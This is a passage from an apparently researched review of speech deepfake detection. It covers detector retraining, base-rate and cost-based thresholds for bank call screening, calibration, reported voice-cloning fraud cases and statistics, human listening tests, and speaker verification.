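Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025), in *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, measured the value of recent examples more directly. They grouped 54 English TTS systems by the MLAAD release that introduced them, from version 2 to version 7. They then gave a post-trained XLS-R-2B detector a short round of fine-tuning on fakes from one release, with an equal amount of genuine speech. These are the EERs:

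| Fakes used for fine-tuning | Version 2 fakes | Version 6 fakes | Version 7 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40% | 5.40% | 6.42% |
| 8 hours from version 2 | 0.05% | 2.65% | 3.99% |
| 8 hours from version 6 | 0.23% | 1.19% | 1.52% |
| 8 hours from version 7 | 0.05% | 0.96% | 0.57% |
| Half an hour from version 7 | 0.46% | 5.04% | 6.35% |

Fine-tuning on eight hours of the newest fakes cut the error on speech from the same generators from 6.42% to 0.57%. Fakes from the previous release worked nearly as well, perhaps because the two releases use similar techniques, such as diffusion. Even the oldest fakes cut the error to 3.99%, but part of that benefit probably came from the genuine speech, which the team took from the same collection for fine-tuning and testing. The further drop from 3.99% to 0.57% is therefore a better estimate of what recent fakes add.

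Wang and colleagues also looked for a sign that a detector needs retraining. They compared the distributions of its internal features on new and older fakes. The distance between the two tended to grow with newer TTS systems, even on a test where the detector still had an EER of 0%, so it could rise before errors do. But the calculation uses only clips known to be fake, which an operator would have to identify first.

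Training on half an hour of new fakes had almost no effect, possibly because the very low learning rate barely changed the model in so few steps. Other methods are meant to work with less data. *Rapidly Adapting to New Voice Spoofing* (2025) reports consistent gains from a handful of examples, using a network designed to learn from small samples, and finds that ordinary fine-tuning works well with larger samples. Glazer, Chernin and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Speech Deepfake Detection Adaptation with Gaussian Processes*, put a statistical classifier on top of a pretrained model. Their method can also adapt to one person's voice from a single example.

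Retraining can also make a detector forget what it learned earlier, as when Shin and colleagues' detector improved on F5-TTS but got worse on ASVspoof 2021. Febrinanto, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Rehearsal with Auxiliary-Informed Sampling for Audio Deepfake Detection*, mix a small, varied sample of old clips into each update. Their method's average EER over five successive datasets was 1.95%, but it requires the old recordings, which an operator may not have. *Traceback Translators Against Forgetting in Continual Fake Speech Detection* (2026) instead proposes freezing the classifier and adding a small component that adapts it to new data.

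### Quantity, variety, freshness and size

Beyond a few hundred hours, the balance of the training data matters more than its quantity. Huang and colleagues merged 12 collections, totaling 6,400 hours, and got an average EER of 3.29% over ten test sets. They then kept at most 500 fakes from each combination of speech source and generator, with genuine speech in proportion. This left 200 hours, but the EER fell to 2.77%. Using all the data but sampling it more evenly gave 2.34%. Eight of the ten test sets come from collections that also supplied training clips. The other two are In-the-Wild, where the 200-hour version did slightly worse than the full merged set (1.34% against 1.21%), and ODSS, a multilingual collection, where it did much better (3.9% against 6.6%).

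More varied training data usually helps, but the effect depends on what varies. In Huang and colleagues' controlled experiments, more sources of speech lowered the EER but sometimes reduced accuracy at a fixed threshold. More generators raised that accuracy without consistently lowering the EER. This may partly explain why Garg, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild*, found that extra vocoders and speakers did not reliably help. Their best detector, trained on one vocoder and few speakers, had state-of-the-art results on In-the-Wild. But they chose that vocoder carefully, and a developer facing unknown fakes may not know which one to choose. The choice of training dataset can also matter a great deal. According to figures cited in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, XLS-R with AASIST had an EER of 49.4% on the social-media speech of ML-ITW after training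 on ASVspoof 2019, and 27.7% after training on SpoofCeleb, which contains celebrity speech.

There is a strong case for fresh training data when the new examples come from the generators under test or closely related ones, but outdated data is less convincing as a general explanation of why detectors fail. Selvarajan and colleagues blame outdated training for the poor results of downloadable detectors on the Podonos test, but AntiDeepfake, which was trained on much newer and broader data, was still only 70.5% accurate there at its default threshold.

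Larger models tend to do better, though the gains are smaller among the largest models. A smaller model can still beat a larger one. With Teffic-Audio's training method, a version of w2v-BERT 2.0 cut down to 106 million parameters had a pooled EER of 3.3%, while WavLM Base, with 118 million, had 9.4%.

Familiar test data can make the benefit of better training look larger than it is. Over eight public collections, Huang and colleagues' largest model had an average EER of 1.65%, compared with 3.94% for AntiDeepfake's XLS-R-2B. But Huang and colleagues' model had trained on material from five of those collections, and AntiDeepfake's on none. On the other three, In-the-Wild, ODSS and DeepVoice, the averages were 0.96% and 1.57%. Huang and colleagues' model, trained on better-balanced data, still had the lower error with less than half the parameters and a sixth of the training hours, but its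 lead shrank from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6.

The large gains on Deepfake-Eval-2024 have the same limitation, since they came after fine-tuning on clips from that collection. The gains from retraining on MLAAD have it too, because the test used the same generators and the same source of genuine speech as the training data.

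## What does an alarm mean when almost all calls are genuine?

Even a well-trained detector wrongly flags some genuine speech. If cloned voices are rare, these false alarms can outnumber the correct ones, even when the detector seldom flags genuine speech and seldom misses a clone. Stefan Axelsson made this point about computer-intrusion alarms in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) concludes that the base-rate fallacy, the mistake he warned against, persists in that field.

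### How many alarms are real?

Suppose, for illustration, that a bank receives a million calls and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, use a cloned voice. If the bank's detector has false-positive and false-negative rates of 5% each, it flags 95 of the cloned calls. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 genuine calls, which is 49,995. The chance that a flagged call uses a cloned voice is therefore 95 / (95 + 49,995), or about 0.2%.

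Bayes' rule gives the general form. The chance that a flagged call is spoofed is the share of all calls that are both spoofed and flagged, divided by the share that the detector flags for any reason:

P(spoofed | flagged) = π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR]

Here π is the share of calls that are spoofed (the base rate), FNR is the false-negative rate and FPR is the false-positive rate.

The bank could instead check only calls that request a large transfer. Suppose there are 5,000 of these, including 50 of the 100 cloned calls, so that one in 100 is spoofed. The last two columns compare the two policies:

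| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | True alarms, all calls | False alarms, all calls | Share of alarms that are real, all calls | Share that are real, large transfers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 16% |
| 1% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% | 91% |

If the detector misses 1% of cloned calls and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, 1% of its alarms are correct when it checks all calls, and half are correct when it checks only large transfers. But checking only large transfers leaves the other 50 cloned calls unchecked, and the detector's error rates may differ for people who make large transfers.

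Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, also suggest limiting checks to high-value decisions. They describe a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions through. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified, but that share falls to 0.9% if only 0.01% are attacks. Since operators rarely know how common attacks are, they recommend reporting this share for a range of plausible attack rates.

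When fakes are rare, catching more of them barely changes these shares. If one call in 10,000 is fake, a detector that caught every fake but had a false-positive rate of 5% would still raise about 500 false alarms for each real one. For half of its alarms to be real, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. The Podonos test is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even a detector that flagged none of the test's 2,262 genuine clips could have a false-positive rate as high as 0.13%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 genuine clips with no false alarms.

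### Choosing a threshold by cost

Whether 100 false alarms per real one is too many depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a particular call is spoofed. Passing the call has an expected cost of p × (cost of a missed fake), and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fake.

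If a missed fake costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the operator should flag any call with a probability of being fake above 1/11, or about 9%. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the threshold drops to about 0.1%.

*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) gives the same rule in terms of the likelihood ratio, which here measures support for "spoofed" over "genuine". The operator should flag a call when

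likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fake) × (1 − π) / π.

ASVspoof 5 assumes a 5% base rate and a tenfold cost, which gives a threshold of 1.9. If the costs stay the same but only one call in 10,000 is fake, the threshold rises to about 1,000, so a threshold suited to the challenge would be far too low for the bank.

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the bank does next. Suppose a successful fraud costs $5,000, and each alarm leads to a callback that costs $5. With the detector that has 5% error rates, the bank would spend about $250,000 on callbacks and prevent $475,000 of fraud, if every callback to a targeted customer stopped the fraud. If the bank blocked flagged calls instead, and each wrongly blocked call cost $50 in complaints and lost business, the false alarms would cost $2.5 million. Ho and colleagues note that more false alarms may be justified when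 the response is a callback before a large transfer than when it is blocking routine calls.

Two systems from the Podonos results that Selvarajan and colleagues reproduce show how costs can change the choice of detector. The last three rows apply their measured error rates to the million calls:

| | Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | NII AntiDeepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the Podonos test | 98.05% | 70.47% |
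| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| False-negative rate | 1.4% | 58.6% |
| Cloned calls caught, of 100 | 99 | 41 |
| Genuine calls flagged | 25,000 | 4,000 |
| False alarms per real one | 254 | 97 |

AntiDeepfake is much less accurate than Resemble's system on a test in which half the clips are fake, but a larger share of its alarms would be correct when almost all calls are genuine. Resemble's system would catch 57 more cloned calls and raise about 21,000 more false alarms, or 367 for each extra fake caught. It is the better choice only if missing a fake does more harm than about 367 false alarms. If missing a fake does less harm than about 97 false alarms, neither system is worth using at its default threshold. The Podonos clips are read speech, so the rates on real calls could be quite different.

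A detector's accuracy on an evenly split test can rise while it becomes less suitable for detecting rare fraud. In June, Podonos measured a false-positive rate of 1.5% and a false-negative rate of 5.0% for Aurigin AI. By October, the rates were 2.4% and 1.1%, and accuracy had risen by 1.5 percentage points. In the bank example, a detector with the October rates would catch about four more cloned calls than one with the June rates, but raise 9,000 more false alarms.

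### When the scores do not fit the threshold

A detector can rank clips well and still classify them poorly at the threshold it ships with, as SSL-AASIST did on In-the-Wild. Training data alone can move the best threshold. *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026) compares a version trained on varied genuine speech with one trained on varied generators. It reports nearly the same EER for both on In-the-Wild, but the false-alarm and miss rates were equal at a score of −1.38 for one and 1.45 for the other.

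The cost rules also need scores that work as probabilities or likelihood ratios. A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the clips it scores as 80% likely to be fake are fake. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers group clips by the detector's confidence and average the gaps between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy. *Trusted Fake Audio Detection Based on Dirichlet Distribution* (2025) uses a version with equal numbers of clips in each group, because confidence scores are often unevenly spread.

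Developers can improve calibration without retraining the detector. They use labelled clips to find two numbers, a and b, that make a × score + b as close as possible to the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. *WeDefense* (2026), a paper on a detection toolkit, reports results for a detector with a pretrained front end that was calibrated this way on the ASVspoof 5 development set. The detection cost at a fixed threshold fell from 0.121 to 0.047 on that set. On the evaluation set, which has different attacks, it fell from 0.417 to 0.224, still nearly five times the calibrated figure for the development set.

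Ordinary calibration can matter more than a new design. In *QBFF* (2026), a new kind of layer in XLS-R detectors cut the expected calibration error on ASVspoof 5 from 0.169 to 0.078 with one back end and from 0.190 to 0.095 with another. After ordinary calibration, the detectors without the new layer had the lower error.

Adjusting scores without labels is riskier because the result depends on the mix of genuine and fake clips. When Zhou and Wang rescaled SSL-AASIST's scores using their average and spread on the incoming recordings, its false-positive rate on In-the-Wild rose from 78.7% to 89.9%.

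Even a perfectly calibrated probability is valid only for a particular base rate. Suppose a detector calibrated on equal numbers of genuine and fake clips rates a call as 99% likely to be fake, which is odds of 99 to 1. If only one call in 10,000 is fake, the correct odds are 99 to 9,999, so a call that appears on a bank employee's screen as "99% fake" has only about a 1% chance of being fake.

A likelihood ratio does not include a base rate, so the user has to supply one. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection*, which discusses evidence in court, describes a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000 as moderately strong support and one above a million as extremely strong. If one call in 10,000 is fake, moderately strong support means a 9% to 50% probability that the call is fake, and extremely strong support means at least 99%.

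### Leaving uncertain calls undecided

A detector can also abstain when the evidence is weak and leave the decision to a person or another check. *SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for phone networks that can log a call, challenge the caller or drop the call. The operator chooses the false-alarm rate for each response. On simulated telephone speech, with attacks that were also in the training data, the system's equal error rate was 5.05%. Dropping calls at the threshold that gives this rate would cut off about 50,000 of every million genuine callers, so the threshold for dropping a call has to be much stricter than the one for logging it.

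Abstention helps only if the detector tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. In *FADEL*, Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to estimate its own uncertainty and found that its average uncertainty was higher for spoofing methods with higher EERs. This is encouraging, but an average over many clips does not show that the detector would be uncertain about the particular calls it gets wrong.

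In *Do Compact SSL Backbones Matter for Audio Deepfake Detection?* (2026), Kulkarni, Dowerah and colleagues looked for overconfidence in small pretrained models, which take less computing power to run. They gave six models of about 100 million parameters the same back end and training data. The best did well for their size. mHuBERT-Final, a HuBERT model pretrained on 147 languages, had a higher average EER over 14 test sets than XLS-R with AASIST (9.0% against 7.0%), but a lower pooled EER (11.1% against 12.5%). Its scores therefore seem to shift less between test sets.

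To test the detector's confidence, the team made three altered copies of each clip, using a simulated internet-phone codec, added noise, and changes in speed and pitch. They averaged the detector's probabilities over the copies and measured how much the EER rose compared with the unaltered clips. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when the detector gives one class all the probability and highest when it gives both classes equal probability.

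| Pretrained model | In-the-Wild: rise in EER (points) | In-the-Wild: uncertainty | FakeOrReal: rise in EER (points) | FakeOrReal: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Base | 1.0 | 0.38 | 42.5 | 0.42 |
| mHuBERT-Final | 0.4 | 0.36 | 46.0 | 0.39 |
| WavLM Base | 13.9 | 0.27 | 44.1 | 0.27 |
| WavLM Base+ | 13.1 | 0.21 | 44.7 | 0.17 |
| XLS-R with AASIST (larger) | 1.8 | 0.23 | 45.0 | 0.26 |

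On In-the-Wild, the two WavLM models lost the most accuracy but were more confident than the HuBERT models. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that WavLM is overconfident and would fail to refer many doubtful calls for human review. But XLS-R with AASIST was about as confident as the WavLM models and lost little accuracy, so high confidence alone is not a warning sign. An operator would need labelled clips to tell whether a model's confidence is justified.

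The FakeOrReal results are a stronger reason for caution. The alterations reduced every model's performance to near chance, yet WavLM Base+ was more confident there than on In-the-Wild, and even the HuBERT models' uncertainty rose only slightly. A rule that referred uncertain calls to a person could therefore have missed a near-total failure. The study did not test such a rule directly, for example by measuring how many errors remained after removing the most uncertain clips.

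### Scoring a call every second

A phone call usually lasts much longer than a test clip, so a detector can score it repeatedly, one window at a time. The likelihood ratios from these windows can be multiplied only if the scores are independent. But all the windows share a speaker, a phone and a line, and a bad line that distorts the first score will probably distort the tenth too. Multiplying the ratios would then overstate the evidence. Ten windows that each favoured "spoofed" by 2 to 1 would appear to favour it by 1,024 to 1 together, enough to pass the threshold of 1,000 in the earlier example.

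Scoring a call repeatedly also creates more chances of a false alarm. *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (Roy, 2026) divided conversations into two-second windows that start one second apart, which gives 59 scores in a one-minute call. Suppose each window of genuine speech has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁹, or 45%, in a one-minute call and 95% in a five-minute call. If the errors all fall in the same 1% of calls, the chance stays at 1%. Real calls are probably between these extremes.

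A system can reduce false alarms by combining scores from several windows of a call before it acts. *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026) suggests averaging the last few seconds or waiting until enough recent windows exceed the threshold. Banerjee and colleagues use a running average that gives recent scores more weight. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) describes a detector that looks for signs of a scam in what people say. In one harmless call, the risk score rose to 0.71 in the first window, when the speakers exchanged a phone number. The detector then gave that window less weight as the call went on.

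Roy's system smooths the scores, starts marking speech as fake when the smoothed score reaches 0.55, and stops only when it falls below 0.35, so small fluctuations do not switch the alarm on and off. It also ignores suspicious passages shorter than two seconds. On 40 one-minute excerpts from genuine meetings, one detector marked 1.7% of the seconds as fake and another marked 0.4%. The first figure amounts to about 41 seconds. Because each marked passage lasts at least two seconds, these could all come from one excerpt or be spread over as many as 20, so the false-alarm rate per call could be anywhere from 2.5% to 50%.

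Roy then replaced about three seconds of each excerpt with a clone of the same speaker's voice, made with F5-TTS. One detector completely missed the clone in 35 of the 40 excerpts, and the other in 31. Roy attributes this to the absence of F5-TTS from the detectors' training data. Smoothing may also have hidden some of the clones. The experiment didn't include longer F5-TTS passages, so it can't separate the two effects.

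Waiting for more speech also delays the alarm. Ho and colleagues propose measuring the "decision margin", the time between a system's intervention and the moment the victim can complete the requested action. If a caller can obtain a passcode in 20 seconds, a detector that needs 30 seconds of speech will raise its alarm too late.

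## How much fraud uses cloned voices, and can people hear the difference?

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how many calls use a cloned voice, and nobody has a reliable count. Police and journalists have described some frauds in detail. Complaint statistics cover far more victims, but few of those victims could tell whether the voice they heard was synthetic.

### Relatives, executives and officials

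Some fraudsters pretend that a relative is in danger. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes how Deborah Del Mastro, in Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number one morning in May. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying and apologising. He ordered Del Mastro not to speak and to leave the house. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. He finally told her she would find her daughter at a grocery store. The daughter wasn't there, so Del Mastro phoned her and learned that she had been at work the whole time.

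The evidence for cloning in this case is that a mother recognised the voice. She heard a short burst of panicked speech, which an actor might have produced. The police are still investigating. A clone would at least have been easy to make. Arshad cites a 2025 Consumer Reports assessment in which four of six popular cloning products let researchers copy a voice from public audio after only ticking a box to say they had the right to do so.

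The sums are much larger when fraudsters call people who can move a company's money. In February 2026, Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of the parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. It asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the request. Molesini told his finance department to make the transfers, mainly to China and Hong Kong, and the bank lost €95 million ($108 million). Fideuram noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities abroad, who helped recover about €53 million.

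This account comes from Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Both banks declined to comment, so the loss and the cloning are well reported but not officially confirmed.

US prosecutors describe a similar method in an indictment unsealed in New York in November 2026. They accuse Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of targeting thousands of companies and stealing more than $129 million. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the group often began by emailing the accounting department in the chief executive's name. A phone or video call followed, in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes the face. The impostor then referred the employee to a fake lawyer, who gave payment instructions.

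ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that the alleged victims include a hospital system in Missouri, which lost $4.8 million, and a British financial technology company, which lost $11.6 million. The defendants are awaiting extradition, and no court has tested the charges. Prosecutors say Soall had a handwritten script for playing the lawyer. An employee who has never spoken to the lawyer cannot compare voices, so that part of the fraud could work without a clone.

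Fraudsters also pose as officials. Reuters reports that in 2025 a caller using an imitation of an Italian minister's voice persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad. The money was later recovered. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) describes a US case in which police say scammers copied a sheriff's voice.

A caller who claims to work for the victim's bank rarely needs to sound like anyone in particular, because most customers don't know the staff. Such a caller might use a synthetic voice to hide an accent or to place many calls at once, but the customer would have no familiar voice to check it against. (Using a clone of the customer's voice to get past the bank's own voice check is a different attack.)

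### The FBI's figures for 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI marked 22,364 of these complaints (2.2%) as "AI related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). The label is new, so it cannot yet show a trend.

A complaint gets the label if it mentions artificial intelligence at all. A complaint about a fake investment scheme that advertised an "AI trading system" would presumably count, even if the victim never heard a synthetic voice. The label would miss complaints from victims who mistook a cloned voice for a real person, because they would have no reason to mention AI.

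The table shows investment fraud and the five crime types closest to the calls described above. "Business email compromise" covers fraudulent payment requests to companies, including those made by phone. The last column gives AI-related losses as a share of all losses from each type of crime.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
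| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Some of it involves synthetic voices, since the FBI describes fake endorsements by celebrities and executives, but fraudsters also use AI to write thousands of different chat messages. The total therefore doesn't measure losses from voice cloning alone.

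The other five rows add up to $79 million, or 0.4% of all reported losses. Cloned voices account for only part of that, because business email compromise includes emails written by chatbots and romance fraud includes invented profiles. The FBI's closest figure for voice cloning is the more than $5 million that victims reported losing to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. The FBI describes cloning as the method, but does not say how many cases were confirmed. The $5 million may also leave out some similar calls, because each complaint has only one crime type and a fake kidnapping like Del Mastro's could count as extortion.

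The FBI's breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. It adds up to 13,496 AI-related complaints and $799 million, below the totals of 22,364 and $893 million, so the figures in the table may be too low.

The New York indictment is another reason to think so. It covers about 20 months, from July 2024 to February 2026. If the alleged $129 million was spread evenly over those months, about $77 million of it fell in 2025, more than twice the FBI's figure for all AI-related business email compromise that year. Some victims were outside the United States and may not have complained to the FBI, and others may have complained without mentioning AI. A few large frauds can also make up most of a year's losses. The Fideuram theft alone was larger than the five rows combined.

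### Missing complaints and unconfirmed clones

Many victims never report the fraud. In Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme FRONTLINE, victims describe shame, ridicule from family and dismissive police. Americans reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025 to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency. The agency estimates actual losses in 2024 were close to $200 billion.

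Other estimates of total scam losses differ widely. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, put US losses in 2025 at about $68 billion. The Consumer Federation of America estimates $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, which suggests that the federation multiplied all the FBI's figures by the same number. If so, the $6.3 billion is no better a guide to voice cloning than the FBI's $893 million. Using one multiplier also means assuming that victims of AI-related fraud are as likely to file a complaint that mentions AI as other victims are to file any complaint.

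Surveys include people who never complained, but they also rely on what victims believe. In the Gallup survey, 12% of reported scams involved AI or a deepfake, much higher than the FBI's 2.2%. The two figures are hard to compare because the FBI also counts crimes that are not scams, such as harassment.

Victims usually have little evidence about whether a voice was cloned. Few people record their calls, and someone who remembers a voice as "exactly like" a daughter's may have heard a clone, a good mimic or a stranger crying. News stories about cloning may encourage some victims to assume it, while others may never consider it because they still think they spoke to a real official or lawyer. The FBI argues that many victims do not realise how much AI is involved, noting that AI-related complaints account for only $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses. But that gap could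 equally mean that most investment fraud doesn't depend on AI.

Even a recording may not show whether a voice was cloned, because detectors perform unevenly on telephone speech and unfamiliar generators. Investigators can get stronger evidence from a suspect's computer or an account with a cloning service, but only if they find a suspect. These statistics therefore cannot provide a base rate for cloned calls.

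### Listening tests

If people could reliably hear that a voice was synthetic, victims' accounts would be better evidence and the fraud would succeed less often. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest test of this ability, a public online game in which 1,768 participants made 35,532 judgements. Each round played one English clip, which the participant could replay before choosing "real" or "fake", and then revealed the answer. The fakes came from 138 text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems, and the game more frequently played clips from the systems that fooled people most often.

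Participants were right 68.7% of the time. The table compares the results with those of *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021), an earlier study that used the same game with fakes from ASVspoof 2019 LA:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 472 | 1,768 |
| Systems that made the fakes | 13 | 138 |
| Accuracy on fake clips | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy on genuine clips | 72.7% | 64.1% |
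| Overall accuracy | 72.8% | 68.7% |

In 2026, participants wrongly called 35.9% of the genuine clips fake. Müller and Choong conclude that people have come to distrust real speech rather than become worse at hearing the traces of synthesis.

The numbers only partly support this. People who only became more suspicious would call more genuine clips fake, but they would also catch more fakes. A standard model of such decisions assumes that each clip gives the listener an impression of "fakeness", and that these impressions follow one bell curve for genuine clips and another for fakes. Under this model, the 2021 group would have caught about 80% of the fakes if it had called genuine clips fake as often as the 2026 group did. The 2026 group caught 71.2%, so it was also worse at telling genuine clips from fakes.

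The two games also used different recordings. The 2021 game presumably took its genuine speech from the studio recordings of ASVspoof 2019 LA, while the 2026 game used genuine clips from LJ Speech, In-the-Wild and ASVspoof 5. Some of these clips are much rougher, which could have made real people sound fake. To find out whether public trust itself had changed, researchers would have to play the 2021 clips to new listeners.

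Participants caught 76.8% of fakes from flow-matching systems such as F5-TTS, but 65.9% from systems that predict codec codes one at a time and 61.3% from commercial services. A fraudster can choose any of these, so the average across all fakes overstates how well people would detect the most convincing ones.

Accuracy rose slightly with practice, from 67.0% in the first five rounds to 71.0% among people who had played more than 15, and levelled off after about 20. Some of this gain may be due to better listeners playing longer, since only 136 participants reached round 50. Age and native language had almost no effect, while self-described IT experts did about four points better than everyone else.

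Earlier tests gave similar results. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 listeners spotted 73% of speech deepfakes. Their accuracy did not differ between the two languages tested, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. A review of 56 studies, cited by Müller and Choong, found an average accuracy of 62% on audio.

A listener's opinion is weak evidence when measured by the likelihood ratios used for detectors. At the 2026 error rates, people call 71.2% of fake clips and 35.9% of genuine clips "fake", so that verdict only about doubles the odds that a clip is fake. If one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, a call that a listener judges to be fake has only about a 2 in 10,000 chance of using one. A verdict of "real" cuts the odds by slightly more than half.

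Müller and Choong also ran a detector that combined wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST on the same clips. It was 94.5% accurate overall, but only 83.7% accurate on fakes from systems that predict codec codes. Its training data mixed public and private material, and the test clips came from public collections, so it may have been trained on speech from some of the same generators. The comparison shows that these clips contained evidence that people missed, but not that a detector would outperform people by as much on a phone call.

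### From a listening test to a phone call

Participants in a listening game know that many of the clips are fake and only have to find them. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) argue in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* that such tests overestimate people's ability to detect synthetic speech because they leave out the real situations in which people hear it. In their experiment, 47 participants acted as moderators for an imaginary social network and marked any parts of 20 clips that sounded artificial. Five clips were genuine, five were fully synthetic and ten were a mixture, all with quiet background sound.

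Erscoi and Kinnunen's participants detected fully synthetic speech at a rate below chance. The scoring was much stricter than Müller and Choong's, which makes the result look worse by comparison. Erscoi and Kinnunen divided each clip into 0.2-second windows and counted every unmarked synthetic window as a miss, so someone who correctly suspected a clip but marked only one moment would have been scored as missing nearly all of it. Participants also rated fully synthetic voices differently from genuine ones on qualities such as how mechanical they sounded, so they noticed a difference even when they did not mark it.

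Some participants in the experiment also saw a label identifying the recording's source as trusted, and they spent 32 seconds less on each clip on average. Neither the label nor the other contextual cues had a clear overall effect on accuracy, but the shorter listening time matters for fraud because callers often supply such a label themselves. Before the lawyer called, Molesini had received a message that seemed to come from Messina. In a 2024 fraud at the engineering firm Arup, which Arshad also describes, a finance worker first suspected phishing, but then joined a video call, recognised the faces and voices of several colleagues, all of them fake, and paid out about $25.6 million.

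A phone call also gives the listener less information, because it carries a narrower band of sound than the clips in these tests and the victim cannot replay it. Most test clips contain calm speech, often read aloud, while a fraudster may play a few seconds of sobbing. The man who called Del Mastro ordered her not to speak, which kept her from asking questions that a recording could not have answered.

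Listeners in these tests did not know the real voices. Knowing the voice could help a victim notice a poor copy, but it may also make a good copy more persuasive. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people tend to drop their defences when a voice resembles one they know. None of the experiments tested clones of listeners' own relatives during a frightening call, so we can't use the 69% accuracy to predict how often victims would notice the deception. In the two cases where the reports explain how the fraud was discovered, nobody heard a flaw in the voice. Del Mastro discovered it by phoning her daughter, and Fideuram by noticing something wrong with the transfers.

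## Can a bank still accept a voice as proof of identity?

Some banks and public agencies use speaker verification, in which software decides whether a caller's voice matches the customer's. When a customer enrols, the software stores a numerical summary of their voice, called a voiceprint, and compares later calls with it. To enrol at Centrelink, Australia's welfare service, callers repeat "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times, then wait for an officer to confirm the enrolment, according to Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*.

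### What the software compares

A neural network turns each recording into a vector called a speaker embedding. Developers train the network on many people's speech, so that two recordings of one person give vectors that point in similar directions and recordings of different people do not. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) used 5,994 training speakers and averaged the vectors from several enrolment recordings. When someone calls, the system computes a new vector and accepts the caller if its cosine similarity to the customer's stored vector exceeds a threshold.

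Voice verification works well against people who make no effort to sound like the customer. *SASV 2022* (Jung, Tak and colleagues, 2022) reports an equal error rate (EER) of 1.63% in such a test for ECAPA-TDNN, a common verification model. But the software measures only how much a caller sounds like the customer. In 2017 a BBC reporter's non-identical twin got into the reporter's HSBC account by imitating his voice. HSBC said Voice ID was very secure but that it would review ways to make the system more sensitive, according to Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*.

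Cloning software is designed to produce speech that sounds like the customer's. *t-DCF* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes the worst case, in which clones get the same range of similarity scores as the customer's own speech. A verifier that wrongly rejects 1% of customers would then accept 99% of clones. Raising the threshold would not help, because the verifier would still reject customers and clones at the same rate.

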